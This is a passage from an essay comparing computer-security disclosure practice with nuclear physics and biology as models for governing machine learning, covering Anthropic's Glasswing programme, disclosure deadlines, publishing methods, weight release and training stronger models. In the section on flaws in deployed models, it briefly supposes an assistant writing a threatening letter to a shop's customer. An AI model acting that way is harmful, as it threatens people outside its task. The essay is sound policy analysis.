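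OpenAI had also given GPT-2 to selected partners first, but they had little to repair with it. Glasswing was much closer to coordinated disclosure, because its partners could find and patch flaws in their own code before attackers had a comparable model. But Anthropic has less control over the delay than Mara had, since she could choose when to publish Tallybox's flaw unless someone else found it first. The defenders' head start ends when attackers get a comparable model from anyone, and Anthropic has no say in what other developers release.

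Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. Counted from 7 April, that lag ends between early October and early November 2026. So the head start was running out at about the time Anthropic opened up access and both companies announced shorter deadlines. An average lag is only a rough guide to when a particular ability spreads, and a criminal group also needs computers and some skill to use a downloaded model well.

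Six or seven months would have been more than enough for Tallybox, where the patch took seven weeks and a typical firm had installed it six weeks later. It was not enough for the open-source projects in Anthropic's records, which had patches for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws when the period ended. Glasswing's corporate partners may have a much better record, but outsiders can't tell. KIberblick notes that Anthropic's ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch.

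As with Spectre and Meltdown, large companies got a head start over smaller ones. Choosing them first is defensible because one repair at Apple or Microsoft protects many people. But the makers of Tallybox would have had to wait, and they would have needed the model's help more than Apple did.

### Finders who also build the tools

Project Zero and Anthropic changed their deadlines without asking a standards body. Like rain forest puppy and CERT/CC in 2000, they made rules only for their own conduct. Anthropic's new deadline for less serious flaws is 45 days, the same deadline CERT/CC has used since 2000.

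But Project Zero and Anthropic report so many flaws that their private rules affect a large part of the field. When rain forest puppy announced a policy, a vendor might encounter it once or twice. Anthropic has sent reports to 680 projects, and the volunteers who run many of them can't opt out of having Claude read their code. Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most. Anthropic's announcement mentions no consultation, although the company promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

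Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also develop the models that make rediscovery more likely. As these models find more flaws, deadlines get shorter and maintainers have more need of a model to keep up. Anthropic offers eligible maintainers six free months of its Claude Ultra subscription, which helps them and is also a good way to gain customers. Garrity suspected from the start that Glasswing was partly a marketing campaign, and noted in November that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws he could trace to Anthropic. That low count is weak evidence against the danger, because early reporting is meant to keep attackers from exploiting the flaws.

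A commercial interest doesn't make the companies' reasons false. If Anthropic stopped looking for flaws, other people's models would still find them. These companies can also send a proposed patch with the report, which earlier finders mostly couldn't do. Google is also bound by its own rule, because Project Zero reports flaws in Google's products too. In 2021 Google took an average of 53 days to fix them, so it would have to be much faster to meet a 30-day deadline.

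Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding in its ledger, so people can later confirm that the details match what it recorded. Partnership on AI had recommended the same method for unpublished papers. Garrity used the ledger to dispute Anthropic's account of its own results, and KIberblick used the dashboard to dispute Garrity's. But outsiders cannot check the claim that rediscovery is rising, which is the basis for both new deadlines. They would need to know when each vendor first received a report of a flaw and when any later reports of the same flaw arrived, and neither company published those dates when it announced its new rule.

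## Is computer security a closer model for machine learning than physics or biology?

When Anthropic finds a flaw in curl, it can follow a disclosure practice that finders and vendors have been adjusting since the 1990s. That practice helps less when Anthropic has to decide whether to publish a training method or build a stronger model. Physicists and biologists have also had to decide what to do with work that could kill people. Physicists agreed to stop publishing and biologists agreed to stop some experiments, which finders and vendors never did.

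### Physicists stop publishing

By January 1939 physicists knew that a neutron can split the nucleus of a uranium atom, a process called fission. If each split released enough neutrons to split other atoms, the result would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted his colleagues to keep such results from Germany. When he raised this with Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*).

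Szilard still came close to succeeding. By early April, leading American and British physicists supported a plan for journals to accept papers, to establish who was first, but not print them. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep the pact, and expected to lose credit and research money if others published. They also thought a bomb was many years away. On 22 April they published an estimate that each split released three to four neutrons, and scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it.

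American physicists tried again in the spring of 1940, after war broke out in Europe. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin chaired a committee that reviewed papers on fission for journal editors, and within weeks it controlled what American journals printed about it. Taking part was purely voluntary, according to the official US history, Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

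Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, but the result was withheld. German physicists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on carbon and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

The physicists governed themselves only briefly before the government took over the uranium work and imposed its own secrecy, which the army was not ready to loosen until 1946 (APS News, 2024). Information about nuclear weapons became "born secret", meaning it is classified by default until officials decide to release it.

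### Biologists stop experimenting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by combining genes from different species. Some feared that a harmless gut bacterium carrying the wrong gene could cause disease, perhaps even cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and several colleagues published a letter asking everyone to pause the riskiest experiments. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

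In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume recombinant DNA research with safeguards matched to the danger of each experiment, and only four or five voted against. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted their statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). The NIH funded most of this research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules.

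A harder case came in 2011, after two teams with NIH money had altered H5N1, a bird flu, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. A government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would help someone misuse the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board recommended publishing both papers in full, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over publication.

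Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers had announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. They extended it to a year, then decided among themselves to end it.

### The fields side by side

| | Computer security | Nuclear physics, 1939–40 | Biology | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs researchers? | Companies and governments; many finders work alone | Universities and institutes | Universities, mostly on public grants, and companies | Companies for the strongest models; universities and individuals for much else |
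| Cost of entry | A computer and skill | Rare skill and a powerful radioactive source | A laboratory | A computer to test or adapt a model; data centres to train the strongest |
| Control through funding or materials | Very little | Uranium and graphite by the ton | Public funders can refuse grants | No main funder; the strongest models need many specialised chips |
| Is there a fix? | Usually a patch | No adequate defence against a bomb | Vaccines or treatments for some diseases | Partial repairs to models; little or nothing for some misuse |
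| How fast does the fix spread? | Days to years | Not applicable | Months to years | At once on the developer's servers; unreliably to downloaded copies |
| Can the harm be undone? | Often, though not the theft of data | No | Outbreaks can end, but deaths are permanent | Sometimes; nobody can recall a released model |
| Who is responsible? | The vendor | The state that builds the bomb | The laboratory and its funder | The developer for its own service; often unclear for copies |

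The first three rows mostly favour computer security as the model. The last four cover what happens after something goes wrong, where machine learning often looks more like biology or even physics.

### The case for security

Asilomar's rules took effect quickly because one agency paid for most of the work. Companies pay for the strongest AI models, and refusing a grant has no effect on a company that doesn't need one. Biology still has the same problem with privately funded work. In July 2026 the US government ended federal support for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens, for example by making them spread more easily. The policy does not yet cover private laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

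Companies working with recombinant DNA did eventually get binding rules, but not from Asilomar. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted safety rules in 1977 that also covered companies, although the National Library of Medicine writes that none of the proposed federal, state or local laws passed. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) describes research by the historian Robin Scheffler, who found that firms stayed in the city partly because the rules helped them finance buildings. Lenders wanted to know that a laboratory would still be legal in ten years. When Cambridge accidentally left the rules out of its published bylaws, the biotechnology firm Biogen reminded officials to put them back. The Cambridge rules are encouraging for anyone who wants to regulate AI companies, but they are an example of law, not self-governance.

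Physicists in 1940 could restrict sensitive research more easily than AI researchers can today. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, handled nearly every important American physics paper, and in early 1939 only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were running the crucial neutron experiments. Machine learning researchers can put a paper online without asking an editor, and thousands of people can test or adapt a model at home. People who find software vulnerabilities have always worked under similar conditions, so their disclosure rules don't depend on an editor or on knowing everyone in the field.

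Rules also change faster in computer security. The NIH took two years after Berg's letter to issue full guidelines, and did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978, although a 1977 conference had dismissed the main fear about the bacterium. Google and Anthropic each changed their disclosure deadlines with a single announcement. An AI model may be out of date before a committee like the NIH's finishes its first draft.

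### The case against

Finders can justify publishing because the vendor needs much the same information as the attacker. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* contrasts this with nuclear engineering in the 1960s, when a centrifuge design would have helped a country make a bomb but would not have helped its neighbour build a better bunker. Some AI research, such as a paper on a jailbreak that the developer can block, is like Mara's report. A paper on cloning voices from shorter recordings is closer to the centrifuge design, since it does little to help a bank recognise the clone.

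The people at risk are different too. Tallybox's customers are firms that chose the program and can take it off the internet. Those firms' own customers, whose orders are on the server, have less choice, but the firm can install a patch on their behalf. A person who loses savings to a cloned voice may never have heard of the model that produced it. Residents of Cambridge raised a similar concern about recombinant DNA in 1976. According to Scheffler, the scientists had not considered urban public health.

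The greatest difference may be how much harm one failure can do. Computer security improved by learning from frequent failures. If one embargo in a hundred leaks, vendors in the other 99 cases still get time to write a patch, and everyone can learn from the leak. A laboratory that let one in a hundred of its altered flu viruses escape might cause a pandemic before anyone could learn from the mistake. Experts disagree about whether an AI system could do damage on that scale, and most misuse recorded so far has done far less. But anyone who thinks it possible has good reason not to rely on a practice that corrects mistakes only after they happen.

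Biology has had serious safety failures too. In 2014 the leading US government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu with H5N1. Their safety procedures were among the most developed in the country. Biologists have more practice at physical containment than AI companies have with anything comparable. Containment makes accidents less likely, but it still depends on people following procedures.

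### Judging your own product

Mara did not write Tallybox. She gets credit for finding a flaw in it, while the company would prefer that it had none, so each has a reason to check the other's claims. The flaw was there before she found it, so her decisions affected who knew about the danger but did not create it.

OpenAI, by contrast, built GPT-2, assessed the danger, chose the release dates and benefited from the publicity. Its equivalent in Mara's story is the maker of Tallybox, which has little to do under disclosure rules until somebody reports a flaw. Rain forest puppy, CERT/CC and Google all wrote rules about what should happen after a discovery, but none of those rules dealt with whether a company should have built the product at all.

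Some people in computer security have built dangerous tools and decided for themselves whether to release them, as HD Moore did with Metasploit and L0pht did with its password cracker. An AI developer with a powerful new model has more in common with Moore than with Mara. People in security still disagree about publishing attack tools, so OpenAI had no settled rule to borrow from them. When OpenAI called the staged release of its own product "responsible disclosure", it used the name of a practice for reporting flaws in other people's products.

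The biologists at Asilomar were also judging their own work, and some could expect to profit from it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one of the experiments that worried scientists also encouraged people who hoped to build businesses on gene cloning. In an open letter to the conference, Science for the People argued that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own and called for public participation. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

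US officials later tried to reduce the conflict of interest in flu research. From 2013, the most worrying proposals needed approval from the health department as well as from the agency that wanted to fund them. Epstein explains that the department's review was meant to provide some independence. The independence was only partial, because the agency belongs to the department, but the people who most wanted to do the experiment no longer made the final decision.

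Many AI companies also review their work internally. Partnership on AI points out that university ethics boards generally review research on human subjects before it starts, while the company reviews it describes take place before publication. By then the company has spent the money and finished the model, and cancelling the release would be expensive.

Since the developer's role changes with the decision it faces, no one field is the best model for all of machine learning.

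### Flaws in deployed models

Computer security is the closest precedent for flaws in models that people already use, because a known company can repair at least part of the problem. Biology's grants and containment levels and physics's wartime secrecy have no bearing on repairing such flaws.

Finders can follow the same routine as in software. Developers need to accept reports, protect the people who send them and warn competitors whose models share the flaw. Developers can do all of this, and where they don't, the cause is mostly policy rather than technology.

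The arrangement still doesn't cover some harms. Suppose Tallybox's assistant writes a threatening letter to one of a shop's customers. The customer has no contract with the AI company or Tallybox's makers, and perhaps neither would count the letter as a reportable flaw. If the assistant runs on a downloaded model, the original developer may not know that the shop's copy exists. A disclosure rule doesn't make anyone responsible for finding the customer or updating that copy.

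### Publication of methods

When a paper describes an attack on existing models, the researcher can warn their developers first and set a deadline, but a paper on how to train more capable models has no vendor to warn. The closest precedent for handling that kind of paper is Breit's committee, which reviewed papers before anyone outside a small group could read them.

The committee also shows why authors are poor judges of the danger in their own papers. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting a new element that would undergo fission. Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb, using what physicists later named plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. A few weeks later two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of the same process in the *Physical Review*. Somebody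 who knew all the unpublished work could see the connection, but this required the field to circulate its most sensitive papers among a trusted few.

Credit was a problem for physicists in 1940, as it was later for people who found software vulnerabilities. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates, and Szilard suggested paying young physicists who gave up publishing. Szilard also used the threat of publication himself. When government money for chain-reaction experiments had not arrived by the spring of 1940, he drafted a letter in which Albert Einstein warned the White House that Szilard's paper on building a reactor might soon be in print. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* calls this "political blackmail". 8LGM did much the same to SCO in 1994.

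Machine learning researchers would have trouble copying Breit's committee, which had the journals' cooperation and worked among people who feared the same enemy. Today the researchers who would have to trust one another work for rival companies and countries. The bird-flu board is a more realistic example for peacetime. It saw the papers only after the experiments were over, and it changed its advice within four months.

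That leaves authors, their employers and conference reviewers responsible for individual papers, but nobody responsible for noticing when several harmless-looking papers add up to something dangerous. Companies increasingly have their own reasons to keep methods private, which may prevent some misuse. But they choose what to withhold based on its commercial value, so they have the least reason to withhold dangerous methods that have no commercial value.

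### Release of weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can copy them and nobody can take them back. In this respect, releasing them is more like letting an organism out of a laboratory than publishing a vulnerability. A vulnerability becomes less useful to attackers as users install the patch, but a released model keeps its abilities indefinitely.

The comparison with an organism also has limits, because a virus spreads without help, whereas a model does nothing until somebody runs it. If the main danger is that a model finds software flaws, the security precedent fits quite well even for weights, because defenders can use a head start like Project Glasswing's. It fits poorly when a model could help someone make a disease that has no vaccine.

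Withholding dangerous models can also fail as Szilard's effort did in 1939, through a single refusal. Suppose ten companies have each trained a dangerous model and each has a 95% chance of keeping it private. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten models stay private is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A norm that most people follow is therefore much more useful for vulnerabilities than for models, because one broken embargo leaves the others intact.

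At Asilomar, Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, promoted biological containment, which meant using organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH guidelines required some experiments to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would be expected to survive. It would help AI developers to have an equivalent, a model that stayed harmless even after a stranger had retrained it. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, but a user who has the weights and that material can train the model on it.

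Delaying release can still be worthwhile when the worry is accidents rather than attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a text generator that produces offensive writing nobody asked for. Its developers can hold it back until they have corrected it, a delay similar to the time a vendor spends on a patch.

The developer is responsible for testing the model before release, since only the developer can still decide not to release it. It can ask outsiders to test the model and publish what they find. Sites that host the files can remove them, though copies will remain elsewhere. After release, the people who run the copies are responsible for what they do with them, and no one is responsible for the model as a whole.

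### Training a stronger model

Of the three fields, computer security offers the least guidance on whether to train a stronger model. Physics offers less guidance than its reputation suggests, because Szilard and his colleagues withheld papers but kept working. In June 1940, as Breit's censorship was taking hold, several of them recommended spending about $140,000 on experiments toward a chain reaction. They wanted to keep Germany from building a bomb first and had no plan to prevent the bomb altogether.

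Biology is the closest precedent here because biologists and their funders have sometimes decided whether to do an experiment at all. The 1974 pause was voluntary and everyone kept to it. But it covered only particular experiments, it was meant to end with a conference, and most of the people it affected depended on the same funder. An AI company that paused on its own could not be sure its rivals would follow.

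Under the 2013 flu rules, a proposal had to meet seven conditions to receive funding. One was that the altered virus could also arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. Studying such a virus could help people prepare for it, whereas a virus that would never arise naturally could cause an outbreak only through the research itself.

The principle would rule out very little in AI. A stronger model won't arise in nature, but a developer can nearly always say that a rival will build one soon, and may be right. Unlike evolution, rivals also react, so each company that trains a stronger model gives the others a reason to hurry. Other conditions would apply better to AI. One required that there be no safer way to answer the scientific question, and another that the laboratory could adequately manage the risk of an accident.

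Officials left the No Blue Sky principle out of the 2024 version of the rules, which Epstein considers a mistake. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) went much further and declared that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the policy denies funding to seven kinds of work, including work on mirror life, which means microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for five years.

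Banning research in advance also has drawbacks. The government had already suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told the publication that the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. For AI used in biology, officials have not prohibited funding and will instead set up a group to monitor it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

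Controlling AI through materials would work better than controlling it through grants. The first American committee on uranium recommended buying 50 tons of uranium oxide and 4 tons of graphite, and its advisers soon considered ore from the Belgian Congo. Training the strongest models takes large numbers of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. A government could count and restrict the chips. Researchers could not do this on their own authority, just as Szilard could not have restricted the supply of uranium.

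The AI community can still act before a model exists. A company can publish the conditions under which it would stop training and let outsiders judge whether those conditions have been met. Employees can refuse to take part, and researchers elsewhere can criticise the decision. But the people who would bear most of the risk don't work for AI companies, and nobody in the field has the job of deciding on their behalf whether to accept it. In Cambridge, the city council made the equivalent decision after months of public hearings.
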